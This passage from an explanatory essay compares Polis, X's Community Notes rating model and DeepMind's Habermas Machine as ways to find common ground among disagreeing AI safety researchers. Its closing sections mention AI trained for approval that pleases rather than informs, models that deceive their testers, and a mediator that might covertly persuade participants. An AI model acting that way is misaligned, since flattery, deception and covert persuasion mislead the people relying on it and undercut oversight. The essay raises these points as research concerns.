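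Polis leaves the statements as people wrote them. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine, which produces a single text, with Polis, which shows how people disagree. Polis may suit researchers who want to know where they differ. But votes don't record reasons, a limit that Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) raise in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Two people may vote for accident reports for opposite reasons. The results can also be hard to use. A Dutch organization stopped using Polis after one experiment because the "consensus" was a set of statements with no real connection.

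### Community Notes

Users of X can write notes that add context to a misleading post, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the program's original title, describes the model behind this decision. The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

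Here μ is the general tendency of users to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this user is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. X publishes the note if i_n is at least 0.40. The software learns the viewpoint scale from whatever best accounts for differences in how people vote, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, so nobody labels users as liberal or conservative.

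Suppose 80 users are in a camp at +1 on the scale and 20 are in one at −1. μ is 0.30, and i_u is zero for every user because all are equally lenient. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0.

| | Camp at +1: helpful | Camp at −1: helpful | Everyone: helpful | i_n | f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

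For note A, the model predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 in the first camp and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 in the second. Viewpoint explains the whole difference between the camps, so note A's own score is low even though more people liked it.

The example leaves out the penalty that the software applies to large values when it fits the model. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports a penalty of 0.15 for the i terms and 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. So when either kind of term could explain a note's ratings, the software tends to attribute the ratings to viewpoint, and a note needs clear support from both camps to be published.

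*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that applied the same formula outside fact-checking, to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, with votes for "agree" in place of "helpful". AI safety researchers could do the same, but a single scale might serve them badly. A researcher may side with MIRI on how dangerous AI is and with the skeptics on how much power governments should have, so a statement that appeals to both sides of the first disagreement can still split people on the second. X uses only one scale because more would risk fitting noise in the data, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes, and a few dozen voters would provide too little data to model both disagreements reliably.

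People can also try to cheat by coordinating their ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies this kind of manipulation and lists several protections that X adds to the basic model, including a search for groups of users who rate together.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

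Each member first writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank them. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes and picks the winner. It repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves. They then write criticisms of the one they ranked highest, and the software uses these to draft new versions. The members rank the new versions, then choose between the best early statement and the best revised one. This takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to each other.

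To compare the machine with people, the designers formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. In other groups that had a round of criticism, members preferred the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time.

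The designers also measured whether groups became less divided, using an index that subtracts the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In another 75 groups, members only read and rated each other's opinions, and the index didn't change. Mediation therefore seems to have reduced division more than exchanging opinions did. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general and not from AI.

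Much of the agreement may have been on wording. Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds, but in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. So in at least 26.9% of rounds, people kept their opinion and still preferred the group's text to their own.

The designers repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move at all. AI safety researchers who have argued with each other for a decade probably hold opinions that are hard to shift, more like the public's on Brexit than on prisons.

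No independent team seems to have replicated these results with human groups. Simulated participants would be cheaper but may give misleading results. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave language models the starting answers of people from 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In two additional analyses meant to make the comparison fairer, the simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human ones, by 34 to 44 percentage points. Reaching consensus did not indicate that a simulated group had the right answer. These findings also count against *Habermolt*'s proposal to save people time by letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

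### AI help with an adversarial collaboration

After two camps of psychologists disagreed in a scientific journal, Mellers and colleagues used AI to look for an experiment rather than a shared statement. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where those people live.

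Language models extracted and organized each camp's claims from the published debate, which helped to identify the central disagreements. The models also proposed first designs for experiments, which the scientists refined into two experiments and registered in advance. The experiments varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities, so that the faces matched the local minority only some of the time.

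The participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the faces matched. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants didn't reach that kind of agreement on probabilities in eight weeks. But the psychologists could run a decisive experiment, which is impossible for the question of a catastrophe by 2100. Mellers and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so they don't claim that AI brought the camps closer. They suggest that it can reduce the effort of collaborating and make the process seem fairer.

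None of these projects brought AI safety researchers together to argue about AI risk. A LessWrong post called *habermas machine* explains the system to that forum's readers but doesn't test it on researchers who disagree, such as Christiano and Yudkowsky.

### What approval leaves out

In the Community Notes model, the statement that AI poses some risk to humanity would score very well, since skeptics and worried researchers can both accept it. The statement that the risk exceeds 5% would score badly because it divides them. When people disagree about a number, software that rewards approval will favor vague statements over precise ones. An organizer could work out roughly where each group stands by having people vote on whether the risk exceeds 0.1%, 1% and 10%, but it would be simpler to ask for their estimates.

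The Habermas Machine's designers, Tessler and colleagues, recognize part of this problem in a 2026 paper. They write that the machine's statements were informative in small groups but might become short and bland in large ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level and see where a point had disappeared, though each level is also another chance to drop an idea that only a few people hold.

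The designers also point out that a group statement can record a disagreement, such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y". This is probably the most promising use for AI safety. A group might state that everyone accepts that current models sometimes deceive their testers, but that they disagree on whether training can prevent this in far more capable systems. The statement would resemble the output of the language models that sort podcast arguments, except that the people concerned would have corrected and approved it. But the machine was trained to pick statements that people endorse, and it is unclear whether it would pick the one that describes their disagreement most accurately.

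Some critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself never said that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. The designers reply that people may endorse a statement as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it, and that participants remain free to reject it. They concede that private mediation can lose the trust and empathy that people build when they meet. Researchers could also lose the chance to discover misunderstandings, which Herd and his critic did only because they could answer each other directly.

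Approval is also no evidence of truth. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and its designers say that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Other researchers have judged AI tools by accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compares two ways of helping people judge controversial factual claims despite their prior beliefs: a debate between AI systems, and a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer only half the time. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* reports that arguing with a language model can improve forecasts. Studies like these need questions with known answers, so they could more easily help researchers with forecasts for next year than with forecasts for 2100.

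### Minority views and persuasion

A mediator that looks for broad support might ignore people with unusual opinions. To check this, Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those written after the round of criticism. This suggests that each side gets its share, but it doesn't show whether the statements include people's reasons. Someone who agrees with the majority that AI is dangerous, but for a reason nobody else has thought of, would count as part of the majority even if the statement left that reason out.

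General-purpose language models did less well at a larger task. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing life. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else's.

The Habermas Machine's designers propose showing participants its predictions of their preferences so that they can correct mistakes. Correction would be especially important for AI safety researchers, because the machine learned to predict preferences from data on members of the British public discussing public policy. It may be bad at predicting which small change of wording would make a sentence about deceptive models unacceptable to someone at MIRI. An organizer could also change the vote-counting rule to give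 minorities more weight.

The machine might also persuade people instead of helping them agree. The designers found no relation between how often its statements leaned toward the majority and how far a group moved toward the majority's view. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the analysis could have missed a small effect, and people may not feel pressured by skillful persuasion. The machine used an old language model, and AI systems have since out-persuaded debate champions, so anyone who builds a mediator on a newer model would have to repeat these checks.

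### A mediator whose safety is in dispute

AI safety researchers have particular reasons to distrust an AI mediator. The Habermas Machine chooses statements it predicts people will approve of, and many in the field worry that AI trained to win approval will learn to please people rather than inform them. Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine, is also one of the companies whose conduct the researchers disagree about. Someone who expects advanced AI to deceive its users may refuse a mediator that a colleague without that worry would accept, and the researchers would then also disagree about which mediator to use.

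The designers discuss distrust mainly as "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's results even when they are better than a person's. They recommend explaining how the system works, publishing tests of it and letting users correct it. This may reassure someone merely uneasy about computers, but a safety researcher's distrust may be based on an argument about how such systems learn. The designers come closer to that argument when they note that nobody can easily check whether a statement faithfully reflects 1,000 opinions. They compare this to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't fully check themselves. They suggest having another AI criticize the statement, which won't help a researcher who distrusts both systems, or splitting the task into parts small enough for a person to check, which doesn't depend on trusting a second AI.

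The problem is much smaller with five researchers in a room. They can read all five opinions in a few minutes and check whether a draft misrepresents anyone. The designers suggest that a human facilitator could use the machine only for first drafts and edit them before the group sees them. A researcher who fears superintelligence can still let an old language model draft a paragraph. Those who refuse could use a tool that only counts votes. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions.

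The Habermas Machine also relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and its designers warn that some may learn to manipulate the result by misrepresenting their views. For example, a researcher who wants a moratorium might pretend to hold a more extreme view to pull the group's statement toward a moratorium. The designers want more research on how to detect or discourage this, and don't know whether people would still take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the outcome.
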